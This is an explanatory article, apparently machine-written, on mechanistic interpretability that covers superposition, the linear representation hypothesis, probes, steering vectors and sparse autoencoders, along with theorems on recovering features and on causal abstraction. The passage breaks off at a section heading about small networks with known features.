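# How a Neural Network Divides Into Features, and Whether They Can Be Read and Steered

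## What is being decomposed, and the candidate units

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good, without anyone deciding what each weight is for. A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers can print out every number inside it and may still be unable to tell which ones hold a given fact or produce a bad habit. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the usual procedure in three steps: break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guesses. Much of the field's disagreement is about the first step, because a network's parts are not marked in advance.

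### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token starts as a learned vector, or list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. An *activation* is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one token position.

Most later work follows the description of this machinery in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each position has a running vector, the *residual stream*. A layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Researchers say that a layer "reads" the stream when it multiplies it by a matrix, and "writes" to the stream when it adds a vector to it. Attention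 layers, which carry information from one position to another, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

The architecture gives no reason to expect any single coordinate of the stream to mean anything. One could rotate the whole space and counter-rotate every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before, although a given coordinate would now contain something else. The stream also carries the output of far more neurons than it has dimensions. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a fifty-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream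 outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

### What one neuron reads and writes

A *neuron* here is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. The layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' axes changes what the layer computes. This makes those axes a *privileged basis*, unlike the axes of the stream.

In older models a neuron reads a single direction. It takes the dot product of the stream with an input vector $w_{\text{in}}$ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products), which comes out large when the stream points the same way as $w_{\text{in}}$. A function called ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. Many recent models, Llama among them, use a gated neuron instead, usually of the type called SwiGLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write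 it out for one neuron at a time:

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x_{\text{norm}})\,\times\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x_{\text{norm}}), \qquad \text{added to the stream: } a\,w_{\text{out}}$$

Here $x_{\text{norm}}$ is the stream after a standard rescaling, and $\mathrm{Swish}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is a smooth function similar to ReLU, but slightly negative for negative $z$. The weight vectors $w_{\text{gate}}$, $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ are fixed once training ends. Only the neuron's scalar activation $a$ changes from token to token, so the neuron's contribution always lies along one fixed line. The extra input vector adds parameters, and Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), which introduced SwiGLU, cuts the number of hidden units by a third to compensate.

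The sign of a neuron's activation $a$ depends on the signs of both the gate product and the input product. If the gate product is 3 and the input product is −2, Swish(3) is about 2.86, so $a$ is about −5.7 and the neuron subtracts a multiple of its output vector. If the gate product is −1 and the input product is −2, Swish(−1) is about −0.27, so $a$ is about +0.5 and the neuron weakly adds its output vector. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes a neuron in the final layer of the open model OLMo-7B for which the case with two negative products is the readable one. The neuron's output vector raises the score of the word "again", and both its input vectors point roughly towards "minus again", so both products are negative when the stream already leans towards "again". The text is then typically at a point like "once", with "again" to follow, and the neuron pushes the same way. Its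 largest activations, positive and negative, occur in text with no obvious connection to "again", so a search through only the strongest activations would have missed this pattern.

That neuron strengthens what it detects, but others do the opposite. In the twelve models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, a neuron's input and output vectors tend to point in the same direction in early and middle layers and in opposite directions in late layers, so late neurons more often remove what they detect.

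### Why split a network up

The volume of the space of activations grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so nobody can study it point by point. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) argues that the only way around this is to break activations into independent pieces that a person can understand separately. Researchers could then say how much each piece contributes to a particular output, watch for one while the model runs, or change one and predict the result.

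Most of this work has two practical aims, reading and steering. Reading means finding out from the activations what the network represents, whether or not its output states it. For instance, the operator of a homework helper might want to know, without asking the model, whether it represents the user as a child. Steering means changing behaviour by altering the activations while the model runs. One test prompt in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) is a request for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. Models tend to answer such requests fairly cheerfully, but adding a suitable fixed vector to the residual stream produces a negative account of the shop.

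Neither aim strictly requires a full decomposition. Sharkey and colleagues contrast two approaches. Researchers can take the network apart and ask what the parts do, or they can pick a concept and look for where the network represents it. The second approach takes less work and is often good enough, but it finds only what someone thought to look for. That is a limitation for anyone worried about behaviour the developers did not foresee.

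### Four candidate units

The oldest proposal is that the parts are the neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, defend a version in which a neuron can stand for more than one thing, as long as its strong activations serve a few functions that a short description can cover. They say this would be false if neurons seldom had an identifiable role on their own, if they reached extreme values on inputs that no short description unites, or if no description were precise enough to predict when they fire. The distinctive prediction is that the neuron axes are better places to look than arbitrary directions through the same space, and no worse than directions that a second network has to learn. If that holds, investigators can work on the model without training a second network.

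Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, began from the observation that neurons with one clean meaning seem rare in language models. A case from Bricken and colleagues is a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Units like this are *polysemantic*. The proposed explanation is *superposition*: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, and gives each one its own direction, nearly but not exactly perpendicular to the others. An activation $x$ with $n$ entries is then approximately

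$$x \approx b + f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + \dots + f_m v_m, \qquad m > n,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ its strength on this input and $b$ a constant vector. The scheme works only if the features are sparse, meaning that almost all the $f_i$ are zero at any given moment. It predicts interference: when one feature is active, its overlapping neighbours should seem faintly active too, and the network has to live with that noise or filter it out. On this account a polysemantic neuron is an accident of where the axes happen to fall, and a good enough dictionary of directions ought to be cleaner than any list of neurons.

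Some properties need more than one dimension to represent. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models place the days of the week in order around a circle, and argued that the circle should be treated as one feature. They call a multidimensional feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are not active at the same time. The latitude and longitude of a place name would split into independent parts, and a set of dog breeds, with one direction each, would split into parts that are not active together, but a circle does not split in either way. Their revised formula replaces each term $f_i v_i$ with $V_i \mathbf{f}_i$, where $\mathbf{f}_i$ is now a short vector and $V_i$ is a matrix that places it in activation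 space.

This *feature manifold* account predicts that points between the days of the week also mean something. Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic gives the example of "midnight on Tuesday" in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024). If the network places it between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is evidence for one continuous feature rather than seven separate ones. A dictionary of directions can still cover a curve, but only in pieces, with each direction covering a part. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a model that tracks the number of characters so far in the current line of text along a curve in a six-dimensional subspace. Ten dictionary directions, with two or three active at a time, reproduce 150 points on that curve quite well. Someone who had only those directions might well report ten features instead of one. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) includes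 single directions as a special case, describing activations as sums of points from many nearly perpendicular manifolds, only some of which are straight rays.

The fourth proposal leaves activations aside and takes apart the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, want to know what the network does to its representations, and they object that the usual tools replace its real computation with an imitation of a different mathematical form. Their *parameter components* are pieces that add up to the original weights. In practice they write each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of very simple matrices,

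$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top},$$

each of which reads one direction $V_c$ and writes one direction $U_c$. (A small correction term makes the sum exact.) As few pieces as possible should be necessary on any given input, and each should be as simple as possible. The prediction peculiar to this account is about removal. On a given input one should be able to delete the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, and see the same output. Nothing in the other three accounts implies that. If the pieces are real, editing one of them should also alter the model's behaviour in a foreseeable way.

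The four accounts are more compatible than the debates around them can suggest. The sum over $c$ may have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, so that the components can act on features in superposition. In one of the small test networks of *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced the first method of this family, each component corresponds to one feature in activation space. The neuron and superposition accounts conflict more directly, since they differ on whether the same axes are worth reading.

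### The linear representation hypothesis

The superposition account rests on an older idea, the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks represent features as directions. In the word embeddings of the early 2010s, which give each word one vector, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) recounts a 2016 result by Alain and Bengio, who showed that simple linear classifiers could extract features such as the presence of a cat from the layers of vision models, and did so increasingly well in the deeper layers. The hypothesis generalises from such findings. There is also some reason to expect it, since most of a network's arithmetic consists of linear maps and a later layer can pick out a direction with a single dot product.

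Early statements conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah separated the two ideas in 2024, kept the second, and gave it two tenets, which Hewitt quotes in full. Here, $r(A)$ is the vector by which the network represents feature $A$.

- *Composition as addition*: the network represents features that occur together by the sum of their vectors, $r(A \text{ and } B) = r(A) + r(B)$.
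- *Intensity as scaling*: a stronger or more certain feature has a longer vector in the same direction, $r(\alpha A) = \alpha\, r(A)$. A passage that is probably about Monday, but might not be, should contain a shorter "Monday" vector than one that plainly is.

The restated hypothesis allows for the circle of weekdays. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin. The ray's direction represents the day, and distance along it represents how strongly the day is present. A manifold on which distance from the origin represented something other than strength would break the second tenet. Engels and colleagues accept this reading. Their circles sit inside a small linear subspace, and they reject only the requirement that features be one-dimensional.

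Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak claim, that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong claim, that all or nearly all of them are. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought the weak claim well supported and the strong one speculative. The essay's main point is that evidence for the weak claim is not evidence for the strong one. Searches for directions can succeed many times and still miss features that are not directions. Smith also separates out an assumption that often accompanies the strong claim, that each direction has one meaning a person can understand in isolation. A network might use a direction to store something like a program's loop counter, and no collection of example texts would reveal its purpose.

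The distinction matters in practice because one proposed route to safety is to list every feature in a model and check each for danger. A complete list of directions is a complete list of features only if the strong claim is true, and it probably isn't. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and calls the strong claim almost certainly false for transformer language models, while accepting that directions approximate some features well over a useful range. Smith later thought that the essay's title should have said "is wrong" instead of "could be wrong".

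How far to rely on the weak claim is still disputed. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four unrelated behaviours depending only on the vector's length, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that scaling a vector changes a feature's intensity. Hewitt advises practitioners not to base their intuitions on linearity at all, but grants that this result does not rule out some directions being truly linear.

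### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a labelled property from an activation. The standard form is

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the property is present, and training chooses the vector $w$ and the number $b$ to fit examples with known labels. If activations really are sums of feature vectors, it is easy to see why this can work. Leaving out the constant, $w\cdot x = f_1(w\cdot v_1) + f_2(w\cdot v_2) + \dots$, so a probe for feature 1 needs a $w$ that lines up with $v_1$ and is nearly perpendicular to whatever else tends to be active. It is also easy to see how it can mislead. If every angry message in the training examples is in capital letters, $w$ may settle on the capitals. Sharkey and colleagues make the general point that probes detect correlations,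 and that a property one can read off an activation need not be one the network uses.

A *steering vector* $v$ goes the other way. At a chosen layer, while the model runs, one replaces

$$x \;\to\; x + \alpha v,$$

where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common recipe for $v$ is the difference of means: average the activations on texts that show the behaviour, and subtract the average on texts that do not. Alternatively one can find $v$ by gradient descent, adjusting it step by step until the model's outputs come out as wanted; Hewitt argues that this works better. Both tenets of the linear hypothesis turn into predictions here. Raising $\alpha$ should give more of the same behaviour, and adding two steering vectors should give both behaviours together. Nothing requires the best $v$ for steering to equal the best $w$ for reading, since $w$ has to avoid other features and $v$ has to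 produce an effect downstream.

Both tools need someone to name the property first. The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to get a whole dictionary of directions without labels. It is a second, small network, trained to rebuild the first one's activations from a few active entries. For an activation $x$ with $n$ entries and a dictionary of $m$ *latents*, usually many more than $n$, the basic version, in the form *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives, is

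$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}\rVert_2$$

The first line is the encoder, where $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a list of $m$ offsets, and $f$ is a list of $m$ non-negative latent activations. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each $f_i$ by the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is that latent's direction, then sums the results and adds a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ over a very large number of activations. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty, scaled by $\lambda$, that sums each latent's activation times the length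 of its direction. Without the length, the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking $f$ and stretching $W_{\text{dec}}$. Later variants change the ReLU or the form of the penalty, and some replace the reconstruction error with a measure of how much the model's output changes when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$.

Each latent thus combines something like a probe trained without labels, given by a row of the encoder, with a candidate steering vector, given by a column of the decoder. With more latents than dimensions, endless combinations of latents would rebuild $x$ perfectly, so the sparsity penalty is needed to choose among them. The basic loss can't show whether the chosen combination consists of the network's own features, because no term in it refers to what later layers do with $x$. Bricken and colleagues could therefore use the effects on the model's output as an independent check. The researcher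 also chooses the size of the dictionary, which can change the features it finds. Smith imagines a network that represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. Given enough latents, an SAE may learn nine, one for each coloured shape.

### From neurons to dictionaries and back

Early interpretability work, mostly on image models, studied single neurons and found many that were easy to name, such as curve detectors. Others responded to unrelated things, such as a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. After 2020, as attention moved to language models, such neurons came to seem typical. The superposition hypothesis of 2022 offered an explanation and suggested a remedy, which Bricken and colleagues applied in 2023 by training SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on eight billion activations from a one-layer language model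 with 512 MLP neurons. By mid-2024 Anthropic had a dictionary of 13 million latents for one of its Claude models, but Olah argued that even this missed most of the model's knowledge. He pointed out that the dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while the model could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops.

Gerstner and Schütze cite four studies from 2025 in which SAEs do not always outperform simpler baselines as one reason to keep working on neurons. The first parameter decompositions appeared the same year. Arora, Wu and colleagues then reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents for tracing how a model produces a given output. In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues argued for neurons in a far larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. According to Smith, researchers still find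 SAEs useful for exploring and debugging a model, but fewer now expect an SAE to find the model's true variables.

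## Mathematical conditions for recovering features

If the superposition account is right, someone who records a billion activations still sees only sums of feature vectors. Whether they can recover the features' directions and strengths from those sums depends on what else they assume.

### Why activations alone are not enough

Put the feature directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $W$, and the strengths in a list $f$. Leaving out the constant vector, $x = Wf$. Now take any invertible matrix $R$ of matching size:

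$$x = Wf = (WR)(R^{-1}f).$$

The columns of $WR$ are a different set of directions, and $R^{-1}f$ lists the strengths along them. Both descriptions give exactly the same activation. With two features along the axes of a plane and $R$ a rotation by 45 degrees, an input with strengths $(3, 0)$ has strengths $(2.12, -2.12)$ along the two diagonal directions. Collecting more activations doesn't help to choose between the descriptions, because both fit every activation.

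Some choices of $R$ are harmless because they only reorder or rescale the features. A decomposition is *identifiable* if the data and the assumptions together rule out all other choices. The small example suggests that it might be enough to assume that most features are absent from most inputs. The original description of that input had one active entry, and the rotated one has two. Under this assumption, a rotation will nearly always increase the number of active entries, so one could try preferring the descriptions with the fewest.

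### What sparsity can settle

Superposition adds a second ambiguity. When there are more directions than dimensions, the strengths are uncertain even for someone who already knows the directions. Take three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The three directions sum to zero, so adding an equal amount of all three doesn't change the activation. The activation $x = (1, 0)$ therefore has the code (list of strengths) $(1, 0, 0)$, but also $(1.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, or $(1+c,\, c,\, c)$ for any $c \ge 0$. Only $c = 0$ leaves a single active entry. The usual SAE penalty, the sum of the strengths, is $1 + 3c$, which is also smallest at $c = 0$, so in this case sparsity selects the right code.

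A classical theorem gives a general condition under which this works. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states it in terms of the *spark* of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent (so that one of them is a combination of the others). If the spark is greater than $2m$, no activation has two different codes with $m$ or fewer active entries. If two such codes gave the same activation, their difference would have at most $2m$ non-zero entries and produce the zero vector. The directions for those entries would then be linearly dependent, which is impossible when the spark is greater than $2m$. The three directions above have a spark of 3, so the theorem covers only inputs with one active feature. With two active features, uniqueness can fail because $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, -1)$ give the same activation. Excluding the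 second code requires forbidding negative strengths.

Nobody can compute the spark of a large dictionary, so people use substitutes such as *coherence*, the largest overlap $\mu$ (absolute dot product) between any two unit-length directions. If $\mu(2m-1) < 1$, codes with $m$ active entries are unique. This test is easy to apply but far too strict for SAEs like those in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026), which have 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. They would need a coherence below about 0.013, but the Welch bound, a geometric limit, keeps the coherence of any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions above about 0.033. Failing this test doesn't make the codes ambiguous. Random directions easily satisfy the spark condition, which only requires every 80 directions to be independent, because any 768 of them are almost certain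 to be independent.

The trouble with the spark condition is that it concerns perfect reconstruction. SAEs rebuild activations approximately, and two quite different codes may give nearly the same result. The usual remedy is the *restricted isometry property*, which requires

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse code $z$, where $D$ is the dictionary and $\delta$ a small number. In plain terms, any small handful of directions must be close to perpendicular. Then codes that differ a lot produce activations that differ a lot.

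Nelson and colleagues prove that without some such condition, a fixed dictionary may not determine the codes uniquely. They take two perpendicular directions and add two slightly tilted copies in the same plane. With a tilt of one part in ten, the point $(1, 1)$ has the code $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ using the original pair and roughly $(0, 0, 0.91, 0.91)$ using the copies. Both codes have two active entries, so we can't choose between them by counting active entries. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that trained SAEs contain them. Even so, two SAEs could have the same directions but differ in which ones are active.

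Compressed sensing, the theory of rebuilding sparse signals from few measurements, gives an estimate of how many dimensions a network needs. If at most $K$ of $N$ possible features are active at once, recovery is likely to succeed when the number of dimensions $M$ exceeds some constant times $K\log(N/K)$. For a million features with 40 active, $K\log(N/K)$ is about 405. Even if the constant were as large as ten, a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions would be about big enough, so capacity is probably not the obstacle. But the estimate assumes that the feature directions are known in advance, and a language model's feature directions are not.

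### When the sparsest description is wrong

Go back to the three directions, and suppose that features 1 and 2 always fire together at equal strength. Each time they do, the activation is a multiple of

$$d_1 + d_2 = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

This is also a vector of length one. A dictionary that includes it as a single merged unit rebuilds the data with one active entry where the true dictionary needs two, so it incurs half the sparsity penalty. Better training would therefore make an SAE more likely to find the merged unit, and the mistake can't be detected from the activations at that layer.

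The sparsity penalty can still favour a combined latent when the two features fire together only sometimes. An SAE with spare latents can keep one for each feature and add a third for the pair, which lowers the penalty whenever both are present. Smith's nine coloured shapes arise in the same way.

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) study what training can converge to when the superposition account holds exactly. They also assume that strengths are never negative and that each feature is absent from at least a fraction $S$ of inputs. Their loss contains only the reconstruction error, and sparsity comes from the activation function. They prove that when there are more latents than features, many solutions satisfy the conditions for zero loss, and some of them contain none of the true directions.

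One such solution is easy to build by hand. Since $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ for any number $z$, an SAE can take any set of perpendicular axes, assign one latent to each axis's positive direction and another to its negative direction, and rebuild every activation perfectly. As in the rotation argument, the choice of axes is arbitrary, so a low reconstruction error by itself is no evidence that an SAE has found the features. A penalty or cap on active latents would rule out this particular solution, because about half its latents are active on every input.

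Tang and colleagues also show how training might stall. Let two features point along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and let one latent respond to both while the other never fires. The first latent reconstructs either feature as $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, for a total loss of 1, although a loss of zero is possible. Adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce the loss. They prove that such a point exists for every assignment of features to latents that an encoder can produce, provided at least one latent responds to several features. The theorem doesn't establish how often training stops at such points, because ordinary training adjusts the encoder and decoder together. A related result concerns *feature absorption*, in which a latent for a category stops responding to a subtype that has its own latent. For example, a latent for dogs can stop responding to Border Collies but still respond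 to other breeds.

These theorems apply only in a narrow range of cases. They replace the true loss with one that treats features one at a time, and the error bound for that step requires $1-S$ to be at most one divided by the number of features. This means an average input can have at most one active feature. Tang and colleagues' synthetic test violates this condition, with 1,000 known directions in 768 dimensions and about ten active per input. In that test, a Top-k SAE, which keeps only the $k$ largest latents, found 85% of the directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, while a ReLU SAE found none. The ReLU SAE may have been poorly tuned, since its average best match was 0.21, barely above the roughly 0.15 that the same number of random directions would give. Pinning some latents to directions known beforehand raised the Top-k figure to 88% on the remaining features, but doing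 this for a language model would first require trustworthy directions.

### What recovery theorems assume

*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) offers a more hopeful argument, which begins with why activations should be linear sums. It connects three bodies of work. Identifiability theory shows that a network trained to classify will, under certain conditions, represent the variables behind its data up to a linear map, which is the form $x = Wf$ with $W$ unknown. Compressed sensing and sparse coding then undo the linear map. Since nobody knows the true features of a real model, the last step is to check the result with behavioural tests, such as whether people can spot the odd one out in a list of words that supposedly share a feature.

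Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), the preprint version, that these steps do not fit together well. The classification theorem assumes as many variables as dimensions, which superposition rules out. It also places the variables on a sphere, where typically all of them are non-zero, but the sparse coding step needs nearly all of them to be zero. The theorem also requires a network that has reached the best possible loss on data with a particular cluster structure. The behavioural tests work as a check only if true features are easier for people to understand than mixtures of them, and Smith's loop counter would fail that test despite being real.

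Plain addition of feature directions also loses information about which features belong together. The sum of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" is the same for a blue triangle and a red square as for a red triangle and a blue square. A model that can tell these two scenes apart must represent something beyond those four directions.

Nelson and colleagues ask for less. They count an SAE as identifiable if two independent training runs, given unlimited data, yield nearly the same directions and nearly the same codes, up to order and sign. Their main theorem guarantees this under four conditions:

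- The reconstruction error is low on almost every input.
- The restricted isometry property holds for the combinations of latents that actually occur. This relaxation makes the condition measurable, since checking all possible combinations is hopeless.
- Latents appear in varied company, and in particular no two of them always occur together.
- When a given set of latents is active, their strengths vary independently enough to fill out a region with as many dimensions as there are latents.

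As the reconstruction error goes to zero, so does the disagreement. Nelson and colleagues corrected the last condition after finding that their first version was too weak, because the variety it guaranteed could disappear among inputs that the second SAE also groups together. They found the problem while formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The merged unit shows that SAEs can agree with one another without finding the true features. An SAE with the two true directions breaks the third condition, because those latents always occur together. SAEs with the merged unit could satisfy all four conditions and agree perfectly. Nelson and colleagues say that stability is a minimum requirement and does not establish that the features are the real ones.

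The fourth condition may also fail in practice. Nelson and colleagues consider it pathological for an SAE to use more latents than there are degrees of freedom to represent, but curved features tend to cause this. In the character-counting model described earlier, each position along a single curve activates two or three dictionary directions, so apart from noise their strengths vary together along a line. Curves also bring back the rotation problem on a smaller scale. If activations are spread evenly around a circle, a dictionary of evenly spaced directions can be rotated by any angle and fit just as well.

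Experiments show a gap between theory and real models. Nelson and colleagues modified the standard SAE to allow negative strengths, favour near-perpendicular directions and compute codes in several steps. On random synthetic data, these changes raised the overlap between the latents that two runs activated from 11% to over 99%. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the modified SAE had the lowest reconstruction error of the versions tested, but its overlap was only 38%, slightly worse than the standard SAE's 40%. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the training process causes the low overlap. Another possibility is that the activations don't have the assumed form. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) addresses this possibility by examining what the best dictionary must look like for arbitrary data, without assuming that sparse features generated it.

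### Matching a network to an algorithm

All these theorems treat activations as a fixed pile of data. But activations come from a network that an experimenter can interfere with, and interference gives information that recordings lack. In the merged-unit example, adding $d_1$ on its own and watching the output would show whether later layers treat the two features differently. (The later weights might show it too, which is part of the appeal of decomposing weights.)

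*Causal abstraction* is a way of testing a whole explanation by intervention. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a task from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. An obvious algorithm computes $B_1$, whether the first pair matches, then $B_2$, whether the second does, and answers yes if $B_1 = B_2$.

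Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. Now take the value of $B_1$ from another input, one whose first pair doesn't match, and put it in place of the original value. The algorithm's answer changes to yes. The experimenter does the same thing to the network, copying over whichever activations supposedly hold $B_1$, and sees whether its answer changes too. The proportion of such swaps on which network and algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. If they always agree, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In symbols,

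$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}),$$

where $L_i$ is the network after intervention $i$, $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the corresponding intervention, and $\tau$ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. An exact match need not reveal where in the network each variable sits, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. For that one needs a stricter, "constructive" abstraction, which assigns every variable its own separate block of the network.

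In a network that Geiger and colleagues wired by hand, two hidden neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Both are zero exactly when the first pair matches, so together they encode $B_1$. In earlier work on a trained network, Geiger and others found no set of neurons that played this role, but they did find the algorithm after rotating the hidden layer's axes.

### Too many explanations

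Swapping values is a much more demanding test than rebuilding activations, but more than one explanation can still pass it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The network was small enough for them to list every possible explanation. They found 85 subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly by themselves, each with an average of about 536 consistent ways to label its neurons as logic gates. They also took two different algorithms for XOR and found 159 places in the network where one or the other passed every swap test.

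Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of labelled subnetworks from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the sparsest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates. In a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that worked. Language models must handle far more varied tasks, so fewer explanations may fit them, though nobody has shown this.

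A further problem is that the choice of translation can make a network match an algorithm even if the network never computes one of the algorithm's steps. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes $B_1$ and the final answer, but never $B_2$. Yet one can recover $B_2$ by checking whether $B_1$ equals the answer, and under that translation the circuit matches the original algorithm exactly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted translations, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions: the possible inputs are countable, no two inputs produce the same hidden state, some hidden state at each layer leads to each possible output, and the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The proof works because a complicated enough translation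 can act as a lookup table. It identifies the input from the hidden state, reads off the value the algorithm would have, and after a swap supplies a hidden state that leads to the required answer.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With a flexible nonlinear translation, an algorithm for this task passed 100% of the swap tests on untrained Pythia models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a network that can do the task. But on the task with pairs of objects, an algorithm that copies the first object and works from there stayed near 50% under every translation they tried, probably because the translations were still not powerful enough.

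### Restricting the maps, or settling for usefulness

The obvious reply is to forbid convoluted translations. Geiger and colleagues define implementing an algorithm relative to a class of permitted translations, and rotations were enough for the pairs task. The restriction affected the results in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. With linear maps, the largest Pythia model they tested came close to a perfect match only after training.

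Sutter and colleagues argue that a swap test with linear maps is informative only if the network stores its variables linearly. The test therefore presupposes a version of the linear representation hypothesis and can't be independent evidence for it. They also argue that relaxing the restriction to catch nonlinear variables makes the test trivial again, and that there is no principled way to decide how far to relax it. A restriction also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues used only sets of neurons, without rotations, and still found 159 matches.

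Geiger and colleagues suggest judging translations by how well they generalise and predict. This seems the most promising solution, because the map in the theorem is an extreme case of overfitting that needs complete knowledge of the network and its inputs. But held-out examples of the same kind are not a strict enough test, because the random Pythia models passed it.

Another option is to drop the requirement that an explanation be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position on which an explanation only has to predict a model's behaviour or allow someone to control it. They note that physicists accept both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. However, these two formulations agree across their whole shared domain, while rival explanations of a network have been shown to agree only on the inputs and swaps that someone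 tried. An auditor who wants to predict a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations would still have to test the chosen explanation in similar situations.

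## Small networks whose true features are known

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so nobody can check whether a decomposition of the model is correct. Researchers therefore train small networks on synthetic data, choosing the features and how often each one occurs. They then compare what they find inside the network with the features they chose.

### Five features in two dimensions

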